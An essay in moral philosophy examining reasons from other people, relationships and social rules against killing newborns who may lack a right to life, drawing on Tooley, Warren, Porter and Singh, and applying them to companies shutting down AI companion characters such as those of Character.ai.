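# Reasons from other people, relationships and society against ending beings with no right to life of their own

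## What a right to life requires, and what reasons remain without one

A right to life is a claim that a being has, on its own account, that others not end its existence. Philosophers disagree about which beings have one. Some think it requires mental abilities that newborns haven't yet developed, and conclude that newborns don't have it. Some of these philosophers still object to killing newborns because of what other people want, what parents owe a child, what killing does to the killer, or what a society needs from its rules. These reasons don't require the newborn to have any stake in its own survival, so they might also count against ending other things that have no such stake. The question has recently become practical for AI systems, because companies are shutting down artificial characters that users treat as friends and partners.

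Two cases will recur. In the first, the parents of a healthy two-day-old girl do not want her and will not raise her, but another couple would adopt her at once. In the second, a company runs a companion character, an artificial conversation partner with a name, a manner and a memory of past talks. One user has confided in it nearly every evening for two years. The company loses money on the service and plans to shut it down.

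The companion case is fictional, but it closely resembles real events. Character.ai, a service for talking with artificial characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and told its users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if no workable bid came in. The service still had about 12 million monthly users and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* ("When an AI companion company dies") (2026). A buyer has since come forward. Under the sale described in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adult users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but a court still has to approve the sale at a hearing on December 7 and 8. In China, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have already shut companion services to comply with rules that took effect on July 15, according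 to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026).

For the sake of argument, suppose that in both cases the being has no interest in continuing to exist, so that ending it would not be bad for it. Whether any AI system has such an interest is disputed, and many philosophers would reject the assumption for newborns too.

### Tooley's argument

The philosopher Michael Tooley made the classic case against a newborn's right to life in *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972). He used the word "person" for anything with a serious right to life, whatever its species, and asked what properties something must have to be a person.

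Tooley began by arguing that rights depend on what their holders want. If a man asks his neighbor to destroy something the man owns, the neighbor does not violate his right by destroying it. On Tooley's account, "A has a right to X" means roughly that, if A desires X, others have a prima facie obligation not to deprive A of it. A prima facie obligation holds unless something weightier overrides it.

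Tooley revised that formula because, if "desire" is defined purely by behavior, it could give rights to machines. Some machines search for an electrical outlet when their batteries run low, and by that definition they desire to recharge. Tooley thought it a conceptual truth that things without consciousness have no rights, so he added that A must be a subject of experiences and other mental states, and must be capable of desiring X.

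Tooley argued that a right to life protects the continued existence of a subject of experiences, not the survival of an organism. He imagined a future technology that reprograms an adult's brain, replacing all the memories, beliefs, attitudes and personality traits with different ones. The body would live on, but he thought the reprogramming would surely destroy an individual and violate that individual's right to life.

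In the last step, Tooley held that every desire is at bottom a desire that some proposition be true. For example, wanting an apple is wanting it to be true that one eats the apple. Wanting a proposition to be true requires understanding it, which requires having the concepts it contains. So a being that wants to go on existing as a subject of experiences must have the concept of such a subject and believe that it is one. Tooley called this the self-consciousness requirement.

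Tooley saw that he had tied the right to life too closely to a person's current desires. A man in a passing depression may say he wishes he were dead, a sleeper arguably has no desires at all, and a victim of indoctrination may welcome being sacrificed to the gods, yet killing any of them violates a right to life. Tooley therefore extended the protection to what an individual *would* now want if not for emotional disturbance, temporary unconsciousness or conditioning. All three people still have the concept of a continuing self, so he could still require that concept for a right to life.

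Tooley thought that newborn babies plainly have no concept of a continuing self, any more than newborn kittens do. His view could also explain why most people think it heinous to torture a kitten for an hour but don't think it outrageous to kill one. Wanting a pain to stop doesn't require a concept of a continuing self, but wanting to live does, so a being can have a right not to be tortured without having a right to life.

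Tooley proposed permitting infanticide during the first week after birth, as a workable limit until psychologists could settle the date. Psychological research suggests a later one. *Beyond Infanticide* (Rodger, Blackshaw and Miller, 2018), which opposes accounts like Tooley's, cites research in which children commonly begin to recognize themselves in a mirror at 18 to 24 months, and understand that they persist through time only at three or four years. If a right to life requires that understanding, toddlers don't have one.

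A natural objection is that the baby will soon have the concept. Tooley answered by imagining an injection that would make a kitten grow into a cat with a human mind. He thought it wouldn't be seriously wrong to withhold the injection and kill the kitten. He then claimed that, given the same motive and little effort either way, stopping a process is morally no different from declining to start it. He concluded that it isn't seriously wrong to kill a kitten that has already had the injection, or a newborn, whose potential is of the same kind. The argument depends on his claim about stopping and starting, which he admitted he had not thoroughly defended. Feinberg (1974) argued instead, in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, that a newborn has a right now to live and grow up, because her future interests are emerging so fast that someone can already represent them.

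Rodger and colleagues report that Tooley later replaced desires with interests and counted future desires toward a thing's interests. Newborns still did not qualify for a right to life, because in his view no single person persists from infancy to adulthood to have those later desires. Alan Carter's amendment instead reverses the default, so that others must not deprive A of X unless A expresses a desire *not* to have it. An infant who cannot form that thought can never release anyone from whatever duty they have not to harm her.

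### The condition attached to the conclusion

Even if Tooley is right that newborns lack a right to life, there may be other objections to infanticide. He allowed for this at the outset, writing that infanticide would then be morally acceptable "unless there are other substantial objections". He did not go on to examine what those might be, and suspected that the usual horror at infanticide is a taboo. In the closing pages he omitted the condition and concluded that infanticide soon after birth "must be morally acceptable", which doesn't follow from answering only one objection. In an abstract that now accompanies the paper, he concludes more carefully that such practices are "not intrinsically wrong", which leaves room for them to be wrong because of their effects on someone else.

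Both sides of the infanticide debate have tended to skip the proviso. In *Abortion, Infanticide, and the Wrongness of Killing*, Robinson (2025) points out that philosophers who accept infanticide and those who reject Tooley's premises to avoid it both assume that killing a being with no right to life must be permissible. He also objects that infants have rights over their bodies, which killing them would seriously violate.

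When a being has no right to life, finding some reason against killing it is easier than finding one strong enough to outweigh what people stand to gain. Rodger and colleagues argue that accounts like Tooley's would also permit harvesting newborns' organs and experimenting on live infants. Some defenders of those accounts oppose infanticide on practical grounds, but Rodger and colleagues note that these defenders don't deny fairly simple benefits could outweigh such grounds.

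### Wronging a being, and acting wrongly

Breaking a promise to a friend wrongs the friend, but burning down a museum is wrong without wronging the building. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, and on non-utilitarian views a person who unjustifiably ignores the reasons this creates wrongs the being itself, because he owed it better treatment.

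Feinberg argued that people can have duties *regarding* a thing that are not duties *to* it. Custodians ought to look after the Taj Mahal for the sake of a nation's pride and of those who love its beauty, but the building has no good of its own for them to serve. Regan (1985), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, describes a similar view of animals, on which a man who kicks his neighbor's dog wrongs only the neighbor, by upsetting her or damaging her property, much as if he had smashed her windshield.

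A direct reason against ending a being rests on that being's own interests or nature, and an indirect reason rests on anything else. Robinson's bodily rights are a direct reason, even though they are not a right to life. The kitten's pain is also a direct reason. Neither protects the companion, because it has no body and the shutdown is assumed to be painless.

Regan rejected the view about the dog, and his objection applies to every indirect reason. If animals are protected only because of human feelings, their protection weakens as people stop caring, "perhaps to vanishing point". That result is damning for a dog, which suffers whether or not anyone minds, but much less so for a being with no stake of its own, since it's hard to say what the theory has then overlooked. Still, if the adoptive couple change their minds, one reason for keeping the newborn alive disappears, so whoever decides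 has to check that such reasons still hold.

The *Stanford Encyclopedia* warns against inferring a being's moral status from how wrong harming it would be. It may be worse for a father to kill his own child than a stranger's, yet the two children have the same status. Likewise, strong reasons to keep a companion running would not be evidence that the companion itself has any claim.

### Four kinds of indirect reason

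Feinberg gave early examples of such reasons. He thought that patients with irreversible brain damage who had lost all awareness no longer had interests, so no one could owe it *to them* to keep them alive. But he wrote that there might still be a duty to keep them alive, to protect other people's sensibilities or to foster humane tendencies in ourselves. The reasons relevant here fall into four kinds.

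A **third-party reason** rests on what other people want, enjoy or would lose. For example, the philosopher Mary Anne Warren counted the loss to couples who hope to adopt a newborn as a reason against infanticide.

A **relational reason** comes from a relationship the being is in. The newborn's parents want her gone, so their wishes give no reason to spare her, but they may still have a special obligation not to kill her simply because she is their child. The philosopher Jeff McMahan allows that special relationships may affect how wrong a killing is.

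A **character reason** is based on how the act affects the person who does it, or what it shows about them. Kant, for example, objected to cruelty to animals because he thought people who grow used to it may come to treat human beings cruelly.

A **social-practice reason** against ending a being's life is that doing so would weaken trust and shared rules. One such rule gives every human being full moral protection, and it is simple and hard to misread. If people instead decided for themselves who qualifies, some would set the standard too high and mistreat vulnerable people who do have a right to life.

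Any of the four can exist without the others. For example, a parent may have an obligation even when nobody wants the child, and a stranger may want a child he has no tie to.

### What it means to end an AI system

Ending an AI system, unlike killing a newborn, could be any of several kinds of event. A model is a trained AI system, and its weights are the stored numbers that determine how it behaves. Companion AI is any AI system, or any character run on one, that a user treats as a friend, partner or confidant. A character usually depends on more than its model. 爱范儿 lists a written description of the character, a base model that composes its sentences, a memory system that selects parts of old conversations, and safety rules that limit its replies. A company can change any of these without telling the user. Exported chats preserve the character's past replies but can't generate new ones.

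"Ending" here covers any act that stops a system or character from being available for use. Deleting a model destroys its weights, while retiring it withdraws it from use and may leave the weights intact. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least the company's lifetime. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists the downsides for users and researchers, which are indirect reasons against ending a model, separately from possible risks to the models' own welfare, which are direct reasons. Some companies postpone the ending by offering legacy access, which lets people keep using an old model after a newer one has replaced it.

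A company can also shut down the service around a character. In July 2026 the Chinese app Doubao stopped users from talking to characters they had created or used, but kept the data until October 15, 爱范儿 reports. An update can have a similar effect while the service stays up. Some users grieve when a companion's personality changes, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026). Such an update resembles Tooley's reprogrammed brain, where everything that made the individual recognizable disappears but the brain keeps working. Unlike the reprogramming, though, the update destroys no subject of experiences, on the assumption made here.

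These acts also differ in how reversible they are. If the company in the companion case switches off the service but stores the weights, the character's description and its memories, the user still loses her evening conversations, but a later owner could let her resume them.

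## Asking whether other people want the being kept alive

When a couple wants to adopt a newborn girl, the plainest reason to spare her is that killing her would take her from them. Mary Anne Warren's defense of abortion seemed to permit infanticide as well, so she argued against infanticide, relying mostly on reasons like this one.

Warren (1973), in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, distinguished human beings in the biological sense from persons, who have full moral rights. She listed five traits central to being a person: consciousness, reasoning, self-motivated activity, the ability to communicate on indefinitely many topics, and self-awareness. She thought that anything with none of the five was certainly not a person, and she put fetuses in that group. But a newborn has hardly more of these traits than a fetus about to be born. Warren addressed this problem in a "Postscript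 on Infanticide", dated February 26, 1982. She conceded that killing a newborn isn't killing a person and so isn't properly murder, but she still held that it was "virtually never justified" in her own country and time.

### Warren's premises

Her argument from other people can be laid out in six steps.

1. When parents don't want a newborn or can't care for her, there are usually people able and eager to adopt her and give her a good home.
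2. Killing her deprives those people of a source of great pleasure and satisfaction, and may severely impoverish their lives.
3. Even when nobody would adopt a particular infant, most people value infants' lives and would rather pay taxes for institutions than allow the killing. Their society can afford it.
4. After birth, the infant's survival almost never threatens the mother's life or health, because she can hand the infant over to others.
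5. The mother may prefer that the infant die rather than grow up with strangers, but it isn't clear that this preference amounts to a right.
6. It is wrong to destroy something that others greatly value and will look after, unless keeping it would violate someone's rights.

Warren concluded that, in a society like hers, it is wrong to kill any infant with a chance of a reasonably satisfactory life. (In the passage on taxes, the online copy of the postscript prints "adoptable" where the sense needs "unadoptable": her example is an infant with an extremely severe handicap.)

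Warren never explicitly states the last premise, but her conclusion doesn't follow from the others without it. She comes closer to stating it in a differently worded version of the postscript, given in a philosophy teacher's class notes, *Dr. Y's Notes on Mary Anne Warren's writing "Postscript on Infanticide"*. There she compares infanticide to wantonly destroying natural resources or great works of art. In her 1973 paper, she similarly suggested that people may be reluctant to destroy potential persons because they regard them as an invaluable resource.

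Warren's postscript also gives a direct reason against killing newborns, one that depends on what they are like rather than on what adopters or taxpayers want. She wrote that newborns are so close to being persons that killing them requires a very strong justification, as killing dolphins, whales or chimpanzees does. This is hard to reconcile with her earlier work. In 1973 she judged even a fully developed fetus less like a person, in the relevant respects, than the average fish, and in 1982 she still thought a newborn "not a great deal more personlike" than a nine-month fetus. Together, these judgments make a newborn at most slightly more personlike than a fish, which is too little to group it with chimpanzees. Perhaps she meant that a newborn will *soon* be a person, but then she was relying on potential, which in 1973 she had thought too weak to outweigh any actual person's rights. With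 this reason in doubt, her case depends heavily on what other people want.

The couple would also go without a child if the girl's parents had never conceived her, so their loss isn't specific to killing. Yet few people think fertile couples must produce babies for those waiting to adopt. Warren's unstated premise avoids implying such a duty only because it concerns destroying things that already exist. The couple's loss also depends on a scarcity of infants. Warren pointed out that many people wait years to adopt, but if infants outnumbered would-be parents, killing one might leave no couple worse off, and only the premise about taxes would still apply.

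Peach, who thinks every human being is a person, complains in *Pro-Choice "Personhood"* that Warren had to steer into "the murky waters of utilitarianism", the view that acts are right or wrong according to the total well-being they produce. The complaint is partly fair. Warren put rights first, so no number of disappointed adopters could outweigh a pregnant woman's right to protect her life. But where no right is at stake, she had to weigh pleasures and satisfactions, which don't always weigh in favor of sparing the infant. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan imagines a healthy newborn whose mother has died in childbirth and who has no other family. Three five-year-olds in the same hospital will die without organ transplants, and the newborn's organs match. A couple might want to adopt her, but the parents of the three children want them to live at least as badly. If the only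 reasons for sparing the newborn come from other people, they seem likely to be outweighed.

### What the mother may refuse

Warren acknowledged that a woman who gives up her child for adoption may suffer greatly from not knowing whether the child is healthy, happy or doing well in school. She answered that there are better remedies than killing, such as giving birth parents some news of the child without naming the new family.

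That answer doesn't satisfy everyone. *Are some controversial views in bioethics Juvenalian satire without irony?* describes a proposal by Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva, who argued that a woman whose circumstances change drastically after the birth may find both keeping the child and giving it up too taxing. They suggested that she should then have the option of having doctors kill it, though Minerva later called the idea purely hypothetical. *Clashes of consensus* raises a harder case for Warren, that of people who want not to be the parent of a certain child at all. Adoption isn't an alternative for them, because the child would still exist and news of its progress would only make matters worse.

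So the argument depends on whether anyone has a *right* that the child not exist. Philosophers have looked for such a right in debates about artificial wombs, which might one day let a woman end a pregnancy while the fetus lives on. *Ectogestation and the Good Samaritan Argument* lists three that they have proposed: a right to avoid being or remaining a parent, a right to genetic privacy, and a right to property. Numerous articles argue that all three fail. They look even weaker for a newborn. Parents don't own their children, and those who give up a child no longer have the work or the legal duties of raising her. They are left mostly with the knowledge that she exists. That knowledge may hurt, but people have no general right to destroy whatever it hurts them to know about.

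### When nobody wants the infant

Suppose the adoptive couple change their minds and nobody takes their place. If killing the girl was wrong only because people wanted her, it seems to follow that killing her is no longer wrong, although nothing about her has changed. This is called the contingency objection. Most people would think killing her just as wrong whether or not a couple is waiting to adopt her.

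Warren accepted two limits on her conclusion. First, she thought that killing an infant or letting it die is not necessarily wrong if a society is too poor to care for it without endangering the survival of existing persons and no other society will help. She noted that most human societies, from hunter-gatherers to the Greeks and Romans, had permitted infanticide in such circumstances, and she thought that calling them morally backward for that alone showed a serious lack of understanding. Second, she accepted that doctors may withhold treatment and allow a painless death if an infant's life would be very short or very miserable even with heroic treatment, and the parents don't choose to take on the burdens of prolonging it.

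Warren could accept both limits without agreeing that an infant's protection depends on its popularity, because neither limit has much to do with indifference. In the poor society, people may love the infant and mourn it, but they lack the means to keep it alive, and other people's survival outweighs their wish to do so. In the case of the miserable life, the infant's own suffering is a direct reason in favor of death, and it could prevail however many people wanted the infant kept alive.

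Elsewhere she concedes more, writing that killing infants is wrong "so long as most people feel this way" and society can afford to care for them. In the version of the postscript that Dr. Y summarizes, she says explicitly that destroying an unwanted infant is permissible when a society can't afford *or isn't willing* to care for it. On that wording, infanticide could become permissible even in a rich country if it stopped being willing to care for unwanted infants.

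The infant's protection is more fragile when fewer people would have to change their minds to remove it. One couple can withdraw in an afternoon, while the premise about taxes fails only if most of a society stops caring. The protection also depends on whether a loss counts when people don't know about it. If the parents kill the girl before any adoption agency hears of her, the couple still go without the child they would have raised. Taxpayers who never hear of the killing suffer no distress, so their distress can't be a reason against killing her in secret. Someone who appeals to the taxpayers' wishes can still object that the killing went against those wishes, whether or not they knew of it.

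People can also set out to destroy other people's wish to keep a being alive. A company that wanted to close a companion service quietly could make the characters duller month by month until users drifted away and nobody objected to the closure. Warren's argument would still apply, because the users would have lost what they valued a little at a time, and the reason against taking it from them would count against each change that made the characters duller.

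The contingency objection shows that third-party reasons alone can't explain why killing newborns is wrong everywhere. But it doesn't undermine the more modest claim that when people want an infant to live, their wanting this is a reason to spare her.

### Card's charge

Robert Card raised a different objection in *Infanticide and the Liberal View on Abortion* (2000). He argued that the reasoning in Warren's postscript undermines her main argument for abortion, so she can't both defend abortion with that argument and show that infanticide is wrong.

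In 1973 Warren argued that laws restricting abortion are wholly unjustified because a fetus isn't a person. In 1982 she agreed that a newborn isn't a person either, but thought it wrong to kill one, partly because of what other people want. If other people's wishes can make it wrong to kill something that isn't a person, then proving that a fetus isn't a person doesn't settle whether abortion is wrong. Warren granted that many people value third-trimester fetuses, and that a viable fetus is worth just as much to an adoptive family as an infant is. In *Infanticide*, McMahan says that premature infants and viable fetuses don't differ intrinsically, so he finds it difficult to accept abortion after viability while denying that infanticide can be permissible for a comparably important reason.

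Warren answered Card in the same issue of the journal *Bioethics*, with *The moral difference between infanticide and abortion* (2000). In the postscript she had already argued that this difference lies in the woman's situation. When a wild animal threatens someone's life or limb and killing it is the only way to remove the threat, that person's right to self-protection outweighs the desires of those who would like the animal spared. She thought pregnancy resembles that situation but the period after birth doesn't. She concluded that if doctors could safely perform a late abortion without killing the fetus, and others wanted to adopt it or pay for its care, the woman would have no absolute right to insist on its death.

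Lindsey Porter, in a doctoral thesis on the moral significance of birth, defends the general principle that such an answer needs: killing one being can be more permissible than killing another with the same moral status, because an act's context affects whether it is right. By the time of Card's article, Warren also had another answer, which doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. As Porter explains, Warren (1989) had come to hold that birth brings an infant into a social community and into relationships of care, and that these give it full moral standing.

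The answer about the woman's situation works well when pregnancy endangers her, but less well when a woman in her seventh month wants an abortion to avoid postponing a trip to Europe. Warren wrote in 1973 that such an abortion would not in itself be immoral. In the postscript, however, Warren weighs only the woman's "life and health" against the wishes of others. If a couple are longing to adopt the child, it isn't obvious that avoiding two more months of an ordinary pregnancy outweighs their chance to raise it. Dr. Y's version of the answer is based instead on the woman's rights to freedom, happiness and self-determination, which would cover the traveler.

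On the narrow wording, Card's charge holds against at least part of what Warren defended in 1973. On the broad wording, Warren can keep all of it, but much of her defence now depends on a woman's rights over her own body and life rather than on the fetus's not being a person. In 1973 she called the appeal to control over one's body "at best a rather feeble argument", but she meant that it was feeble against a being with a full right to life. It may be strong enough against the wishes of would-be adopters.

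The exchange is relevant to any being without a right to life. Anyone who wants to end such a being over other people's objections needs some claim of their own.

### Feelings, and preferences about other people's affairs

In 1973, Warren set aside many people's revulsion at late abortion and the fear that it erodes respect for life, writing that "mere emotional responses" can't take the place of moral reasoning. Her 1982 argument depended on what people value, so she seems to have admitted some considerations that she had excluded in 1973.

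Counting the adoptive couple's wishes creates no conflict, because they want to raise a child and so have something to lose, and moral reasoning has to take losses into account. This is different from treating disgust as proof that something is wrong. The taxpayers' case is less clear. They would pay to keep infants alive because they feel that infants' lives matter, and people repelled by late abortion could offer to pay for much the same reason. An offer to pay shows how strong a wish is, but not that it ought to count. Warren granted in the postscript that many people repelled by late abortion would pay, but replied that the woman's right outweighs their wishes. She had therefore moved from excluding such feelings to counting them and finding them outweighed.

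Ronald Dworkin argued that some wishes ought not to count. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) he separated *personal preferences*, about what a person gets for himself, from *external preferences*, about what other people get. A town might have to choose between a swimming pool and a theater. Some residents want to swim. Others never swim but favor the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts both groups, the swimmers benefit from their admirers' wishes as well as their own, and what people receive depends on how well others think of them. A racist's wish that black citizens get less would count in the same way. Dworkin concluded that adding up preferences treats people as equals only if it leaves out external preferences.

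His rule would count only some of the preferences Warren relies on. The adoptive couple have a personal preference, since they want to raise a child themselves. The taxpayers mostly have an external one, about how parents and institutions treat infants they will never meet. Warren brought in the taxpayers to protect infants nobody would adopt, so those infants would lose protection if the taxpayers' wishes didn't count.

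She might reply that Dworkin was worried about unfairness between persons, and that by her account infants aren't persons. But the parents are persons, and if they lose the argument because thousands of strangers disapprove of what they want to do, they are in much the same position as the theatergoers. Another problem is that if a majority's wish to keep disabled infants alive is a reason to spare them, a majority's wish to be rid of them would be a reason to kill them. Anyone who counts only the kind wishes is already judging by some standard other than what people want.

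A narrower version of the tax premise still holds. Some people go beyond approving of care for unwanted infants and provide it or pay for it themselves. Killing an infant they have taken on would destroy something they are doing with their own lives, so their position is similar to the adoptive couple's. This version protects fewer infants than Warren wanted, since it covers only those whom somebody has offered to support.

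### Finding a new home for a companion

Warren expected AI to raise questions of this sort, but she had in mind self-aware machines. In 1973 she wrote that citizens of the next century should be prepared to recognize such robots or computers "as people in the fullest sense". The companion in this case is assumed to have no interest in continuing, so only her premises about other people can give a reason against ending it.

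The first question is who would take the being. Companies can adopt in something like Warren's sense, as Character.ai's buyer would if the court approves the sale. But Warren's adopters were both able and eager, and with an AI companion, the people eager to keep it are often not the ones able to. A user who is eager to keep her evening conversations probably can't run the system herself, while the buyer can run it but wants a business and may rewrite the characters to make them profitable. A sale therefore meets Warren's premise only if the new owner would keep the same character, with its manner and memories, in a form its users still want.

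Adopting the companion also raises a privacy problem that adopting a newborn doesn't. The companion's memory holds two years of a user's confidences, and whoever takes over the character may get them too. Some users would rather have everything deleted than let a stranger own it. Their wish is a third-party reason *for* ending the companion, and Dworkin's rule wouldn't exclude it, because it concerns their own private lives. A company can respect both these users and those who want their companion kept by asking each one before it transfers anything.

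Dworkin's rule excludes many of the preferences people have about such closures. A stranger who finds the shutdown sad and one who finds the user's attachment pathetic and wants the companion gone both have external preferences. The user's own loss still counts. Judging how large it is requires evidence about users' grief and about whether another companion could replace this one. Unlike a couple on a waiting list, who may never get another chance at a child, the user could open an account elsewhere the same evening. That would help if she wants company, but not if she wants this particular character.

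The comparison with infants is weakest on payment. Warren could assume that most people would pay taxes to keep infants alive. Nobody can assume that about artificial characters, so the money has to come from users, buyers or donors. The amount may be affordable. By 爱范儿's figures, Character.ai's monthly loss was 67 to 75 cents per user. If only one user in twenty agreed to pay extra, each would owe $13 to $15 a month, assuming costs and other income stayed the same. A company thinking of closing could offer its users that price before it decides. Some users who care may still refuse because they can't afford it, but if too few accept, Warren's condition that someone be able to provide the care isn't met. Storing a character without running it costs far less, and Anthropic has promised to store the weights of its publicly released models.

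The mother in Warren's case could refuse to raise the child herself, as long as she let others do it. By the same reasoning, a company that is losing money may stop serving the companion, but it has less excuse for deleting the character if someone else would take it over at their own expense. A handover may be impossible if the character works only on a model that the company also uses for its other products, since giving up the character would mean giving up the model. The character's position is then closer to that of a fetus before viability, which nobody else can keep alive, although the company's burden is financial and nothing like a pregnancy.

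Philosophers have offered three grounds for a right to a fetus's death, and these apply differently to a company that wants to end an AI companion. The company may not want to remain answerable for what the character tells people, but selling it under another name could deal with much of that. Trade secrets in the weights, the counterpart of genetic privacy, are a more serious obstacle to a sale, since a buyer could study them. The argument from property is a good one for software, though it is a poor one for children. An employee who leaked the companion's weights to save it would wrong the company, however grateful the users were.

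Owners have the right to decide what happens to their property, but they can still decide badly. A collector who burns a great painting while a museum is offering to buy it acts badly, even though the painting is his. If Warren's comparison of infants with works of art holds for anything, it holds for things like that painting, which have no stake of their own and which other people would gladly look after. A company that deletes a companion only to avoid the trouble of handing it over is like the collector. But protecting trade secrets or users' confidences may well be a reason to delete it that outweighs the users' wishes.

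The possibility of copying changes the loss to other people more than anything else does. There is only one of the newborn girl, so killing her takes her from everyone who wants her, and only one couple can adopt her. A company can copy a character exactly, so two buyers needn't compete for it. If the company deletes one copy while another with the same memories remains in use, the user loses nothing she would notice. The reason against deletion therefore applies almost entirely to the last copy that someone could still run.

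A faithful copy would preserve what the user can clearly lose, which is a partner that remembers her and answers in the manner she knows. She might object that the copy wouldn't be *her* companion, as a collector might refuse a perfect replica of a painting he had loved. The collector has an original to prefer, but it's doubtful that she was ever talking to a single original, because a companion service may send one evening's messages to several machines that all run the same model. If she understood this and still wanted only "the same one", it would be hard to say which one she meant.

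## Asking whether a relationship creates duties of its own

Even if the adoptive couple withdrew, the newborn girl's parents might still have a duty not to kill her, because a father can't end his duty to his daughter by ceasing to love her.

People who appeal to relationships may be making either of two claims. The reasons claim is that a relationship gives reasons to the people in it, so that a mother has a reason to protect her daughter that a stranger lacks. The status claim is that the relationship raises the moral status of the being itself, so that everyone has to treat it differently. Suppose a nurse with no tie to the girl is alone with her. On the reasons claim, the parents' special duty doesn't bind the nurse, although the nurse might wrong the parents by killing their child. On the status claim, the girl's place in a family protects her from the nurse too.

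### Whether relationships can confer moral status

Warren later held a version of the status claim, on which birth brings an infant into a community and so gives her full moral standing. In *The Moral Status of Babies and Our Obligations to Them*, Porter (2012) considers three ways to understand such views and rejects them all.

On one reading, a being matters morally because it matters to persons. Porter finds this circular, or at best a description of how people already behave, which has sometimes included treating disabled humans abominably. On another reading, the fact that people care about something shows that they *ought* to. Porter's counterexample is a man who loves his car. His love doesn't show that the car deserves it, and since nobody can care about everything, he might do better to give some of that love to people.

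On the most careful reading, caring relationships create special obligations, like those within a family, and these can be as strong as anything owed to a person. Porter asks what would then stop a beloved hamster or a vegetable garden from counting as family. Requiring members to be sentient would exclude the garden but not the hamster. Requiring mutual affection would exclude dolls but not a dog that shows affection by bringing its owner's slippers. Requiring the kind of love that only persons can give would exclude the dog, but it would also exclude babies.

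This is a serious problem for anyone who wants relationships to rank infants above animals, but less of a problem for the claim that relationships give people reasons against ending a being's life. A man who keeps a hamster plausibly has obligations to it that his neighbor lacks. The result is absurd only if living in his house gives the hamster a right to life that everyone else must respect.

Porter thinks relationships still matter as part of the context of an act. They can't change what people owe a being for its own sake, but killing a being that others love may harm those others. On this view, the relational reason is hard to tell apart from a third-party reason, and it would disappear if everyone stopped caring about the being. A reason that would remain if nobody cared about the being must have a different source. Later in the thesis, Porter argues that parents have obligations because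 they caused their child to exist. The newborn girl's parents caused her to exist, whatever they now feel about her.

### Giubilini and Minerva's argument

Porter developed the point about context in reply to Giubilini and Minerva, whose article *After-birth abortion* defends killing newborns for the reasons people give for abortion. As Porter sets it out, they argue that fetuses and newborns aren't persons, and that death can harm only persons, because only persons have aims that death would frustrate. They also hold that a being death can't harm has no right to life, and infer that fetuses and newborns have no such right. They conclude that whatever would have justified an abortion, such as the cost of raising a child, would also justify killing the newborn.

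Porter accepts the premises for the sake of argument but denies that the conclusion follows. One example is the tree lobster, a huge stick insect that rats appeared to have wiped out on Lord Howe Island, off Australia. Researchers later counted 24 survivors on a rocky island nearby. A tree lobster has no right to life, but with so few left, people ought not to kill one. In *Of course the baby should live*, Rini (2013) suggests that talk of rights can also distract from the relationship between a newborn and its mother.

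In a second version of the example, a wasp crawls onto someone in bed at night, and fear of being stung is probably reason enough to kill it. If a tree lobster does the same, the person ought to find the courage to move it instead, even though the two insects have the same moral status and the fear is the same. Porter (2013), in *Abortion, infanticide and moral context*, concludes that nobody can generalize about reasons across contexts that differ in morally important ways.

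Pregnancy and the period after birth differ in such ways. While a woman is pregnant, the fetus is inside her body, and it makes sense to call the decision hers. Once the baby is born, the father has the same relation to it as she does, and other people usually have ties to it too. Porter grants that killing a fetus and killing a newborn would be morally alike in identical contexts, but says the contexts are never identical.

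As Porter acknowledges, this doesn't show that infanticide is wrong. Two contexts can differ in ways that don't matter, so someone still has to say which differences matter and how much. But anyone who argues straight from one case to another has to justify doing so. Companies retire word processors all the time, and nobody thinks they wrong anyone. A company would make the same mistake if it reasoned that a companion has no more right to life than a word processor, so whatever justifies retiring the word processor also justifies retiring the companion. A word processor's users have documents to move, but the companion's user has confided in it for two years, partly because the company encouraged her to.

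### Parental responsibility

Prabhpal Singh's *Fetuses, Newborns, and Parental Responsibility* (2019) gives a different answer to Giubilini and Minerva, which, unlike Porter's, depends on the status claim. Singh grants that newborns and fetuses both lack the mental abilities that philosophers usually look for. But he argues that standing in a certain relationship can be morally relevant, and that a newborn stands in one that a fetus does not. A newborn is "the proper object of parental responsibility", meaning that there are people whose job it is to look after her. Singh concludes that newborns have a higher moral status than fetuses, so abortion can be permissible while infanticide is not.

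Whether a pregnant woman has a parent's duties to the fetus depends largely on whether she is already a parent. Singh holds that she is not. Blackshaw and Rodger (2020), in *Parental Responsibilities and Moral Status*, argue that the relationship between mother and child begins during pregnancy. They point out that pregnant women often call themselves mothers, and that psychologists have documented how they become attached to the fetus. They add that, on Singh's view, a woman who miscarries late in pregnancy was never a parent. Singh, in *Defending the Distinction Between Pregnancy and Parenthood*, replied that being called a parent, or feeling like one, doesn't make anyone a parent. Singh compares a pregnant woman, who is on the way to becoming a parent, to a seed on the way to becoming a sprout.

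In the later paper *Abortion, Infanticide, and Choosing Parenthood*, Singh (2024) explains parenthood as a social role. Adoptive parents have no biological tie to their children, while sperm donors have that tie but are not parents in the relevant sense. A society could even give the role to whoever is best at raising children. On this account, biology matters only because most societies have rules that attach the role to it.

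This explains why the newborn girl's parents can't excuse themselves by saying they don't want her. In most societies they hold the role from her birth until someone else takes it over. But her protection then depends on her society's rules. If a society gave nobody responsibility for unwanted infants, those infants would lack the feature that Singh relies on. Warren's argument had a similar weakness, though rules are harder to change than one couple's wishes.

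### The orphan objection

An orphan has no parents, so nobody has parental responsibilities toward her. If newborns have a higher status than fetuses only because someone has those responsibilities toward them, a newborn orphan has no higher status than a fetus. Killing her then seems permissible whenever abortion is.

Blackshaw and Rodger raised this problem early on. They noted that Singh had originally tried to solve it by appealing to intrinsic features that newborns have and fetuses lack, although the account was meant for people who think no such features matter. In reply, Singh called orphans "the only serious problem" for the account and suggested instead that other relationships might protect them, without saying which. Singh also weakened the conclusion from having found *the* difference in status between fetuses and newborns to having found *a* difference. Bobier (2021) argued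 in *Orphans and the relational significance of birth* that Singh still had not dealt with the problem.

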